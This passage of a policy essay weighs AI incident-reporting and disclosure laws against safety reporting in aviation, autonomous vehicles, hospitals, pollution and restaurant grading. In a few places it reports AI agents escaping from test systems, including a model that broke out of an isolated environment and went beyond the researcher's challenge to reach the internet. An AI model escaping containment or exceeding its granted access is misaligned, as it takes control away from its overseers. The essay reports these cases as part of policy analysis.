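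According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure, which came from an investigation backed by subpoenas, is much more useful than anything the public has learned through SB 53. But the lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

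The attorney general's suit could eventually lead to a court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models. He filed it four months after the break-in, which is fast for litigation but slow if the Takeoff scenario holds, and a ruling will take longer.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The Hugging Face break-in came as a surprise, but there was advance warning about Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic found that the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. KQED describes how an early version had escaped from an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, then went further than asked and found a way onto the wider internet. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

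Outsiders largely confirmed the warning. Mythos Preview was the first model to break into a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute uses for testing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

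None of the four laws could have forced Anthropic to hold the model back. SB 53 contains no such power, New York's act had not taken effect, Illinois had not yet enacted its law, and the European Commission couldn't enforce its rules until August. Anthropic chose to restrict the model, which gave defenders about two months before it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June. It didn't need any government's permission for that release, which had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

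Governments could have used those months to protect hospitals, power grids and other systems that Glasswing didn't reach. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing in 2026 for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called Glasswing important but insufficient, and found little sign of a federal response. Members of Congress had written a letter urging better coordination on cyber risks, and under a rumoured executive order, companies would volunteer their models for testing before release. Kapoor and Narayanan had not yet seen concrete federal action even on policies that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency.

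Companies had already agreed to voluntary testing in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after their release. Under such agreements, the government learns about a model, but the company decides what to do with it. The British institute is in much the same position. Kapoor and Narayanan still think testing before release could help if it gives defenders more time, which doesn't require the power to block a release.

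Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the lack of action to the many veto points and procedures that federal policymaking has accumulated, which make it hard for agencies to pass rules, spend money and work together. This matters for the strong claim because a shortage of information plays no part in their explanation. The difficulty makes it tempting for a president to act alone, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over industry. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose this. They are also worried by the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which they see as an example of the state taking control over what AI companies may do.

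The federal government may have some power to restrict AI, but it has no settled procedure for deciding when evidence justifies using that power. It could fail to act on a serious warning, or act forcefully for reasons that have little to do with any warning. The EU's sequence of documents, tests and restrictions is designed to prevent this, but the Commission has had little time to use it.

Mission Local noted in September that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. The White House has also tried to limit state laws through an executive order that, according to IAPP, threatened states with Justice Department lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists California's laws among the targets of the department's AI litigation task force. A government that opposes these laws may end up with less information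 and fewer policy tools.

### Two international declarations

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The Paris Call therefore offers information, but it includes no penalty for withholding it and no power to restrict anything.

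Three weeks later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Human oversight could involve restrictions, depending on what countries agree to.

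Either agreement could help governments tell Diplomacy from Arms Race, because which countries sign, and which then share alerts that embarrass them, would be good evidence of which scenario holds. The agreements would help less with responding to a dangerous model in a country that didn't join.

### A first step or a substitute

People who defend information laws often see them as a first step towards stronger ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls SB 53 a "critical first step" that will produce evidence for later policies, and says policy should not end there. The act itself says that further legislation may be needed if smaller developers' models become dangerous. Others, such as the ControlAI adviser, see information laws as a substitute for stronger ones.

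The substitute reading fits the way these laws came about. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits and a way to shut models down. By the following year, according to an early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the draft of SB 53 contained "a disclosure requirement only" on shutting models down. The draft still included yearly third-party audits, but the final law doesn't. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

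New York is a better example than California because its legislature had already passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases when the governor negotiated a law closer to California's. Even there, the governor might otherwise have vetoed the bill, leaving the state with no law. An information law can also block stronger rules directly. California's SB 53 overrides any rule on catastrophic AI risk that a city or county has adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois allows only the state to regulate AI.

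Once a disclosure law exists, politicians can point to it when people ask for more. After the Hugging Face break-in, Mission Local asked Governor Newsom's office about SB 1047, which he had vetoed. A spokesperson answered that the question left out SB 53, which Newsom had signed to deal with frontier AI. But SB 53 hadn't required OpenAI to report the break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered it. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead.

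The evidence for the first-step reading is more recent. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up two new laws on auditing and to recommend stronger measures. The recommendations came out two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists them:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, in place of the companies' own.
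- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and maintain a verified way to shut their models down.
- In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successor without human input.

With these measures, California would have all three powers, and the last would apply to the internal research that the EU AI Act largely exempts. The governor's office links the proposals to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and to the push to automate AI research. This is the clearest case so far of information about AI leading a government to seek a new power.

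This episode is weaker evidence for reporting laws than for information in general, because the incidents that prompted Newsom to act became public without SB 53. The state might have made the same proposals without the law, although it would have had less to build on. The proposals are also not yet law. Of the two auditing laws that Newsom wants to speed up, SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors from 2029. As Moses points out, neither requires AI companies to be audited.

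LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the Illinois legislature had passed the state's audit requirement by 29 May, well before the Hugging Face break-in, so it is not another case of a state strengthening its law after an incident. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. The law supports a more modest version of the first-step reading, in which one state copies another's disclosure law and adds to it.

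Some companies have changed their position too. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet higher security standards. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the suspicion that this would also hold back competitors that can't afford the same safeguards. OpenAI may want both safety and a commercial advantage, and a rule that helps it commercially could still be a good one. Its request would expand the duties to monitor and secure models, but would not let the state shut one down.

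So far, the substitute reading explains the bargaining of 2025 fairly well, while the first-step reading fits where California seems to be heading. The first-step reading will look much stronger if the legislature enacts the shutdown power, but if it enacts only wider incident reporting, critics will reasonably say that reporting has again taken the place of stronger rules.

The delay before a law takes effect may matter more than which reading is right. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, so a law passed in 2027 would normally start in January 2028. Moses notes that anything faster needs a two-thirds vote, a place in the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. If Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, the state would get its shutdown power after the period when it was most likely to need it.

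## What reporting and disclosure achieved in other industries

California's AI incident reports are still confidential, so the public can't judge what they have achieved. Other industries have collected and published safety information for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. In some industries a regulator could act on what it learned, while in others the government published the figures and left customers, investors or neighbours to respond.

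In all these cases, the people involved already knew what kind of harm they were looking for, such as collisions, infections or toxic fumes. The cases are therefore evidence about whether reporting helps people manage a known kind of risk. They are much weaker evidence about whether information can show which scenario holds, because nobody set up these systems to distinguish between scenarios.

### Near misses in aviation

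On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. As NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by paying NASA to run a confidential reporting system, which opened in April 1976. Pilots had less reason to fear reporting to NASA because it doesn't regulate them.

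The FAA also offered legal protection to people who filed reports. Under the terms in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days will not be fined or have a certificate suspended. The protection doesn't apply if the violation involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, or if the pilot had another violation in the previous five years. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and NASA removes the names and eventually destroys the original.

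By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends each alert to an organisation that can. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots might misread. The FAA has much stronger powers, and in January 2024 it grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s the day after a panel blew out of one in flight.

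NASA credits the reports with contributing to several lasting changes, including a 1981 rule against distracting conversation in the cockpit at critical moments. It also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying became much safer over those fifty years, but better engines, navigation and training also helped, and no comparable country made those other improvements without the reports.

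The design doesn't work everywhere. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would also be reluctant, since they compete fiercely and have been unwilling to share technical details. To encourage participation, Kolt and colleagues suggest giving developers access to others' safety information only if they contribute their own.

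### A helicopter route that nobody moved

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't order changes, found that the danger had been visible for years. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chair, Homendy (2026), told Congress that aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of these encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically, according to KBIA (2025). Pilots also reported about 18 close calls a year through one voluntary reporting programme.

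The helicopter route passed under the approach to one of the runways, and a helicopter flying exactly as instructed might have only 75 feet of clearance. After a near collision in 2013, a group of the airport's own controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route, and repeated the proposal in later years. Senior managers didn't adopt it, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the pilots' chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used that word for dangers on the ground. It removed that part of the route from the charts within about six weeks of the crash.

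The FAA had the information and the legal authority to act on it, but didn't use that authority for more than a decade. Legal authority is necessary for acting on a warning, but it isn't enough. The NTSB's official statement of the cause includes both a failure to evaluate the available data and a failure to act on recommendations.

Better handling of the data might still have helped. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated system flagged 874 risky events around the airport, and FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule. They also worked for the division that directed the traffic. Kolt and colleagues argue that a body that receives safety reports needs independence as well as legal authority, and by that standard this was a poor arrangement.

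Much of the information never reached the people flying the aircraft. Helicopter operators mostly did not know that their aircraft kept setting off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures without waiting for the FAA. Sharing a report widely can therefore help even when the regulator is slow, as long as it reaches someone with their own reason to change.

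Homendy's testimony also shows a harm from false alarms that the worked example left out. Earlier research estimated that 81 to 87 percent of the conflict alerts air traffic controllers receive are a nuisance, and people who get nuisance alerts that often may learn to ignore the important ones. In this case the controller did react, about six seconds after the alert. But if an AI evaluation warned of catastrophe with every new model, people might be ignoring it by the time it gave a warning that mattered.

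### Automated vehicles and the Cruise permits

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The order applies to 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

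NHTSA loosened the order in April 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, some of which they previously had to report within one day. They report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly and don't have to report many minor bumps at all. NHTSA estimates that the changes cut paperwork from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. Consumer Reports (2025) complained that they did little about companies that fail to report crashes. NHTSA says it looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and customer complaints. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

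The definition of a crash is good because it includes any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, which leaves a company little room to decide that an event doesn't qualify. California's AI law leaves out many incidents in which nobody was hurt, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls, and it says the crash reports have informed numerous investigations. It calls the order requiring them an early-warning mechanism. Companies don't have to report near misses or how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Five years of reports can't show whether automated cars are safer than human drivers, let alone how soon automated cars will replace human drivers. The question of how soon is closer to the question of which AI scenario holds.

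One case of a company withholding information followed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. According to Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

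California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The grounds in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) include both misrepresenting safety information and a finding that the vehicles weren't safe, so the department might have acted even if Cruise had been candid. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver. A month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reported.

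Federal penalties came much later and were small for a company of this size. According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay the agency $1.5 million and had by then amended four earlier crash reports that lacked necessary details. It paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of giving the regulator a false record, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

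The state could act within weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate. Under the permit rules, the department could suspend the company's permits first and let it show later that it had fixed the problem. No American state issues permits for frontier models, so a developer that hid a similar fact would probably face a federal penalty, which would come later and cost less.

### Millions of reports from hospitals

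Health services tried to copy aviation's incident reporting. In 2003 the National Health Service (NHS) in England and Wales set up the National Reporting and Learning System, and by the late 2010s staff were filing about two million reports a year, many times more than NASA receives about aviation. The NHS reviewed the most serious reports and issued national alerts based on some of them, but researchers have long disputed how much hospitals learned from the rest.

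Macrae (2016), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argued that health care had copied the wrong part of the aviation model. Hospitals encouraged staff to report everything and treated the number of reports as a measure of success, while airlines put more effort into investigating a smaller number of revealing events and making sure that changes followed. In the same year, Mitchell, Schuster and colleagues interviewed eleven patient-safety experts for *Patient safety incident reporting*. The experts' complaints included poor processing of reports, too little involvement from doctors and too little visible action afterwards.

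Staff reports missed most of the harm to patients, even at two million reports a year. Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, had reviewers read the notes from about 1,000 admissions to one hospital and compared their findings with the staff's own reports. The two methods together found 324 incidents. Staff had reported 17 percent of them, and only 5 percent of those that harmed a patient.

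The totals were also hard to interpret. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed nearly six million NHS reports in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* and found no correlation between how often a hospital's staff reported incidents and its death rate. A hospital might have a high count because it was dangerous or because its staff were honest about reporting incidents. AI incident counts and the databases built from news stories have a similar weakness.

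Fear of lawsuits is one reason for the gaps. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers couldn't obtain the report. But that protection may also stop patients from using the report in court, which would make doctors less accountable. Wei and Heim conclude that a government that wants both learning and accountability may need separate systems for them.

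A few reports can be enough to act on if officials know what to compare them with. By July 1999, the US national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in infants given RotaShield, a new vaccine against a stomach virus. Officials knew roughly how common the blockage was in babies and how many doses doctors had given, so they could tell that 15 was worrying. That month the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to stop giving the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October, less than fourteen months after regulators licensed it.

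Gailmard, Spence and colleagues draw on this kind of history in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* to propose a reporting system for AI. They would start by requiring reports of a narrow set of severe events and making other reports voluntary, so that officials aren't overwhelmed by trivial cases. The NHS experience supports this, although a narrow definition can miss important events, as California's did. They also want regular reviews of what companies must report, so that officials can correct such gaps.

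### Publishing pollution figures

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began publishing the figures in 1989 as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law didn't require anyone to pollute less, but by 1995 reported releases of the core chemicals had fallen roughly 45 percent from their 1988 level.

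Investors seem to have been part of the reason. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies listed in the first release lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value that day. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most when their figures came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

Some of the 45 percent decline may not have been real. A factory only has to report a chemical if it uses more than a set amount, which for many uses is 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, it can stop reporting, and its releases seem to drop to zero. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) calculated that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006)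 compared companies' figures with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions didn't always match the readings.

Other rules, including the Clean Air Act, were also tightening, so we can't attribute all of the real decline to disclosure. Disclosure probably reduced pollution, but by much less than the headline figure. AI laws that apply only above a certain revenue or amount of computing power could produce the same illusion, since a developer that fell just below the threshold would disappear from the statistics without becoming any safer.

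### Restaurant grades, and an effect that disappeared

For years, the standard example of successful disclosure was restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County. In January 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection in the window. Inspectors could already close dangerous kitchens, and the grades gave them no new powers. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent. Simon and colleagues (2005), using a different method, estimated a 13 percent fall in admissions.

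*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that doctors are required to report, and found that the 20 percent drop could not be attributed to grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so cases were bound to fall afterwards with or without grading. The same test found the same apparent effect in other Southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

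The rise in inspection scores is also doubtful evidence of cleaner kitchens, because an inspector may be generous when one more point would earn a restaurant an A. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, which made the grade almost useless for choosing between them. Ho doesn't oppose reporting, and is one of Gailmard's colleagues on the AI proposal.

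The most famous estimate of what disclosure achieved went uncorrected for sixteen years, even though it concerned restaurants, illness and hospital visits, which are all easy to count. Claims about what AI disclosure has achieved will be harder to check.

Data-breach laws, which officials could enforce by suing, provide another estimate. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 analysis by Kesari of state laws that require companies to report breaches to the attorney general. These laws reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. This single analysis suggests that the wording of a reporting duty can matter about as much as having one.

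### What disclosure needs in order to work

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared many American disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They concluded that disclosure works when people can use the information in choices they already make, and when the organisations disclosing it notice those choices and respond. Restaurant hygiene cards meet both conditions, because people see them while deciding where to eat and owners can see customers walk away. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced in 2002 were hard for people to use, because they warned of higher danger without giving people anything in particular to do.

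They counted restaurant grades as a success, partly because of a reported fall in illness, a finding that Ho and colleagues later overturned. Their main condition still makes sense, but less evidence now supports it. The first four rows of the table come from their work, and the last two from aviation and health care.

| Condition | Restaurant hygiene | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can use the information in choices they already make | Yes | For security teams and business customers, but rarely for the public |
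| People agree on a measure | Largely | Rarely |
| The organisation can fix the problem | Usually, by cleaning | Often for software flaws, but not reliably for a model's behaviour |
| It is acceptable if only some organisations improve | Yes | Not for catastrophic risks |
| Small failures happen often | Yes | For hacking and escapes from tests, but not for engineered pandemics or runaway AI research |
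| There is time to correct mistakes | Yes | In slow scenarios |

Cybersecurity comes closest of any area of AI risk to meeting all these conditions. A security team that hears of a flaw already knows to install the repair. Gailmard and colleagues describe a US government pilot that warned over 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems and led them to deal with more than 3 million. The recipients didn't need a new law or an opinion about the future of AI to act.

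A diner can avoid food poisoning by staying away from a dirty restaurant, but cancelling a subscription to an AI model doesn't protect a customer from a pandemic that someone else designs with it. People who lived near polluting factories had the same problem, but investors put pressure on the factories. Investors might do the same to AI companies if they expected lawsuits or lost sales. They might also see a dangerous new ability as a sign that the company is ahead, and buy more shares.

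Fung, Graham and Weil's condition about uneven results is hardest to meet for catastrophic risks. A city is better off if nine in ten of its restaurants become cleaner, but thieves can still steal from the one developer in ten that hasn't secured its most dangerous models. For such risks, a government needs a minimum standard that applies to everybody, and disclosure can at best help it decide what that standard should be.

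Repeated small failures let people learn before a disaster, provided the small failures have the same causes as the large ones. When two aircraft pass 500 feet apart, investigators can see almost exactly how they could have collided. AI developers now have plenty of small failures to study in one area, the loss of control over agents during testing. They can probably learn a lot from these about how today's agents escape from today's test systems. But a much more capable model might escape in some other way, and there may be no small version of an AI-designed pandemic to learn from.

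A common measure lets people compare one company, or one year, with another. Aviation measures the distance between aircraft in feet, and factories report chemical releases in pounds. But Homendy found that the FAA had no objective definition of when two aircraft are too close, and recommended that it create one. AI evaluators are much further behind. METR's time horizon is widely used, but its estimates for the best models are very uncertain, and each developer writes its own thresholds for danger.

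**Time to correct** is the condition that depends most on the scenario. It took about a decade to see what the pollution figures could achieve, and controllers in Washington spent more than ten years asking for a safer route. At their recent pace, AI time horizons would grow about tenfold between annual reports. In Plateau, regulators could refine their definitions, discover which reports are useless and copy what works, much as these industries did. In Takeoff, they might get only one attempt, with no time to improve the reporting system first.

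## Whether other policies hold up equally well across scenarios

A government that expects to have no time to improve its reporting system could focus on defences that work without any report. If those defences also help in every scenario, information-generating policies are not the only robust ones. Several groups have listed policies that they think would help however AI develops, and many of these have little to do with gathering information.

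### Twenty policies for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations drew up the most systematic list in 2026. It began with more than forty possible policies, mostly from two earlier projects it had taken part in. Seven staff members independently scored each policy from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty. They also noted which of the five scenarios it would help in, whether it might backfire in any, and how confident they were in recommending it. Each then voted for ten favourites. The centre kept twenty policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes.

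It rated six of the twenty as very urgent:

- a single European capital market
- hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay
- special zones where companies can build data centres faster
- AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure
- research on making AI models harder to misuse
- basic research on AI safety

Safety research comes closest to an information-generating policy, since it produces knowledge about how AI systems work, but the centre wants that knowledge mainly for building safer systems. The clearest information policy on the longer list is verification infrastructure, which includes hardware that shows where developers train their models, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and ways to test a model without seeing its design. The centre rated this infrastructure urgent rather than very urgent, and hard to carry out. It considered verification essential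 in Arms Race and Diplomacy, where rivals need to check each other's promises, and least needed in Plateau.

Incident reporting isn't listed as a separate option, but its absence is weak evidence against it because the EU AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents. One of the twenty policies would promote the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which covers transparency and risk assessment, in other countries.

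If the seven evaluators are right, at least twenty policies are robust, and most of them are not about information. But their scores can't show whether policies that generate information are better than policies that build resilience. The evaluators asked what would strengthen Europe's position, and a policy such as a European capital market would not help California. All seven worked for the organisation that had written the scenarios. The centre calls its scores indicative, and its conclusion departs from them by listing semiconductors and simpler digital rules among the measures that can't wait, although neither received the top urgency rating.

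The centre also acknowledges that it didn't capture how one policy changes the value of another. This is a serious gap here, because a report is worth much more to a government that can act on it. No one scored how well a policy would help officials find out which scenario they were in, either.

A different panel rated incident reporting highest. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62 to 87 percent agreed that outside audits before release would be. However, the experts did not compare scenarios, and the list left out anything that hospitals, power companies or governments might do to protect themselves. The survey also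 assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it, and these conditions are much of what critics of information policy think is missing.

### Policies that nobody should regret

Narayanan and Kapoor treat information as part of resilience. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they adopt a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, and sort the policies that promote it into four groups. They call the first three "no regret" policies.

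| Group | Policies that generate information | Other policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengthening society in general | None listed | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets |
| Preparing for good defences and good policymaking | Transparency rules for developers; research on risks | Technical expertise in government; international cooperation; AI literacy |
| Measures that help whatever AI turns out to be | Early warning systems; adverse event reports; protection for whistleblowers and researchers | Defences against known risks; incentives for defenders to use AI |
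| Measures that help if AI is a normal technology | None listed | More competition, including open models; several regulators instead of one |

The fourth group might make a superintelligence harder to control, so its policies are not robust. The case for the other defences is that they work against more than one kind of threat. A well-protected power grid is harder to attack whether the attacker is a criminal using AI or an AI system acting against its developer's wishes.

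In the joint Asterisk essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that such controls help with weaker AI systems but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If they are right, resilience does no harm in Takeoff but eventually stops helping. The two groups also agree on several policies that have little to do with disclosure, including more research on making AI systems behave as intended and not letting AI control nuclear weapons or data centres by itself. Their shared support for transparency therefore doesn't set it apart from these other policies.

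Calling a policy "no regret" is also easier than showing that it is. The Institute for Progress chose 23 measures on similar grounds. Two concern transparency and two concern resilience, but seven would extend America's lead in AI, partly through the kind of export controls that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

### Jackson's economic case for resilience

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Jackson (2026) argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage as well as a safety measure. Jackson starts with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Jackson argues that AI agents will make such accidents more common, so a country's success will depend on AI's benefits minus the damage from accidents.

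Jackson considers four futures in which AI brings large benefits, but the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption range from small to much larger than the benefits. A country that gets advanced AI first may fall behind a slower one that handles accidents better. In Jackson's example, the follower's costs are 5 percent lower than the leader's. The table applies the same idea to invented numbers, with each country gaining 100 a year from AI before costs and the follower starting five years late.

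| Leader's yearly costs | Leader's yearly result | Follower's yearly result | When the follower's total is higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | +80 | +81 | After 405 years |
| 98 | +2 | +6.9 | After about 7 years |
| 102 | −2 | +3.1 | From the start |
| 200 | −100 | −90 | From the start, but both lose heavily |

A small advantage in resilience matters most when costs and benefits are close. If AI causes little damage, starting early matters far more than that advantage. If AI causes enormous damage, a country needs much more than a 5 percent saving, and Jackson thinks its survival could then depend on resilience.

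Most of these measures work without anyone knowing who or what caused an incident. Many would also be useful if AI progress stalled, since preparing for engineered diseases also helps against natural ones. In these respects, they are more robust than a reporting rule, which depends on someone acting on the report.

But Jackson sets aside human extinction and radical abundance, and the four futures differ in how much damage AI does, not in how fast it improves, so they don't test how resilience would perform in Takeoff. Resilience also has a weakest-link problem, because a company may not pay to protect itself if an accident can still reach it through a careless supplier. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reach a similar position from military strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster on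 the way to human-level AI, whatever course the technology takes.

Jackson's own proposals include a lot of information gathering. Members of the public would report misbehaving AI through a channel modelled on the "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism. Infrastructure operators would be able to work out quickly what had gone wrong, and local emergency managers would know where companies were using AI. This information mostly helps people find and contain faults, which they can do without knowing which scenario they are in.

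Information-generating policies are therefore not uniquely robust. They may still be the only policies that mainly show which scenario holds, but that is nearly true by definition, because any policy that did so would be classified as information-generating. Other policies also help show which scenario holds, and information is of little use without them. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a Dutch government advisory council spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI. It came out three weeks before ChatGPT and didn't mention large language models. The centre's remedy is to hire people who have recently worked in the industry.

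### When gathering information does harm

In some scenarios, information policies can fail even the low bar of doing no harm.

In Arms Race, news of one developer's progress may make its rivals hurry. OpenAI's quick start on the Navier–Stokes problem is one example, but a clear case involving an official AI evaluation is harder to find. The nearest evidence comes from role-playing exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants responded to an imaginary AI crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor. Participants who believed that whoever built human-level AI first would gain an advantage urged a more aggressive response. Real officials might be more or less cautious than the participants were.

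A government can reduce this risk by choosing what to publish. IFP argues that most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical trends, so publishing those would hardly affect the race, but IFP would withhold details of new breakthroughs. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, favours much more openness. Its "AI 2040" roadmap envisions the United States and China being extremely transparent with each other about AI research to prevent a race, according to Lawfare. Each side would need a way to check what the other reports. The technology for this is immature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on it.

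Sensitive findings can also leak. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where the US cybersecurity agency kept security assessments of chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that they took anything, but they may have had access to information about the plants' weaknesses. A government database of ways around AI safeguards would be at least as attractive to hackers. Officials could avoid building one by examining the evidence at the company and keeping only their conclusions. IFP wants the federal AI testing centre, CAISI, to place staff inside the companies, which would make this easier. IFP also describes a more speculative option, in which a trusted AI system inspects the secret material, answers one agreed question and then has its memory wiped.

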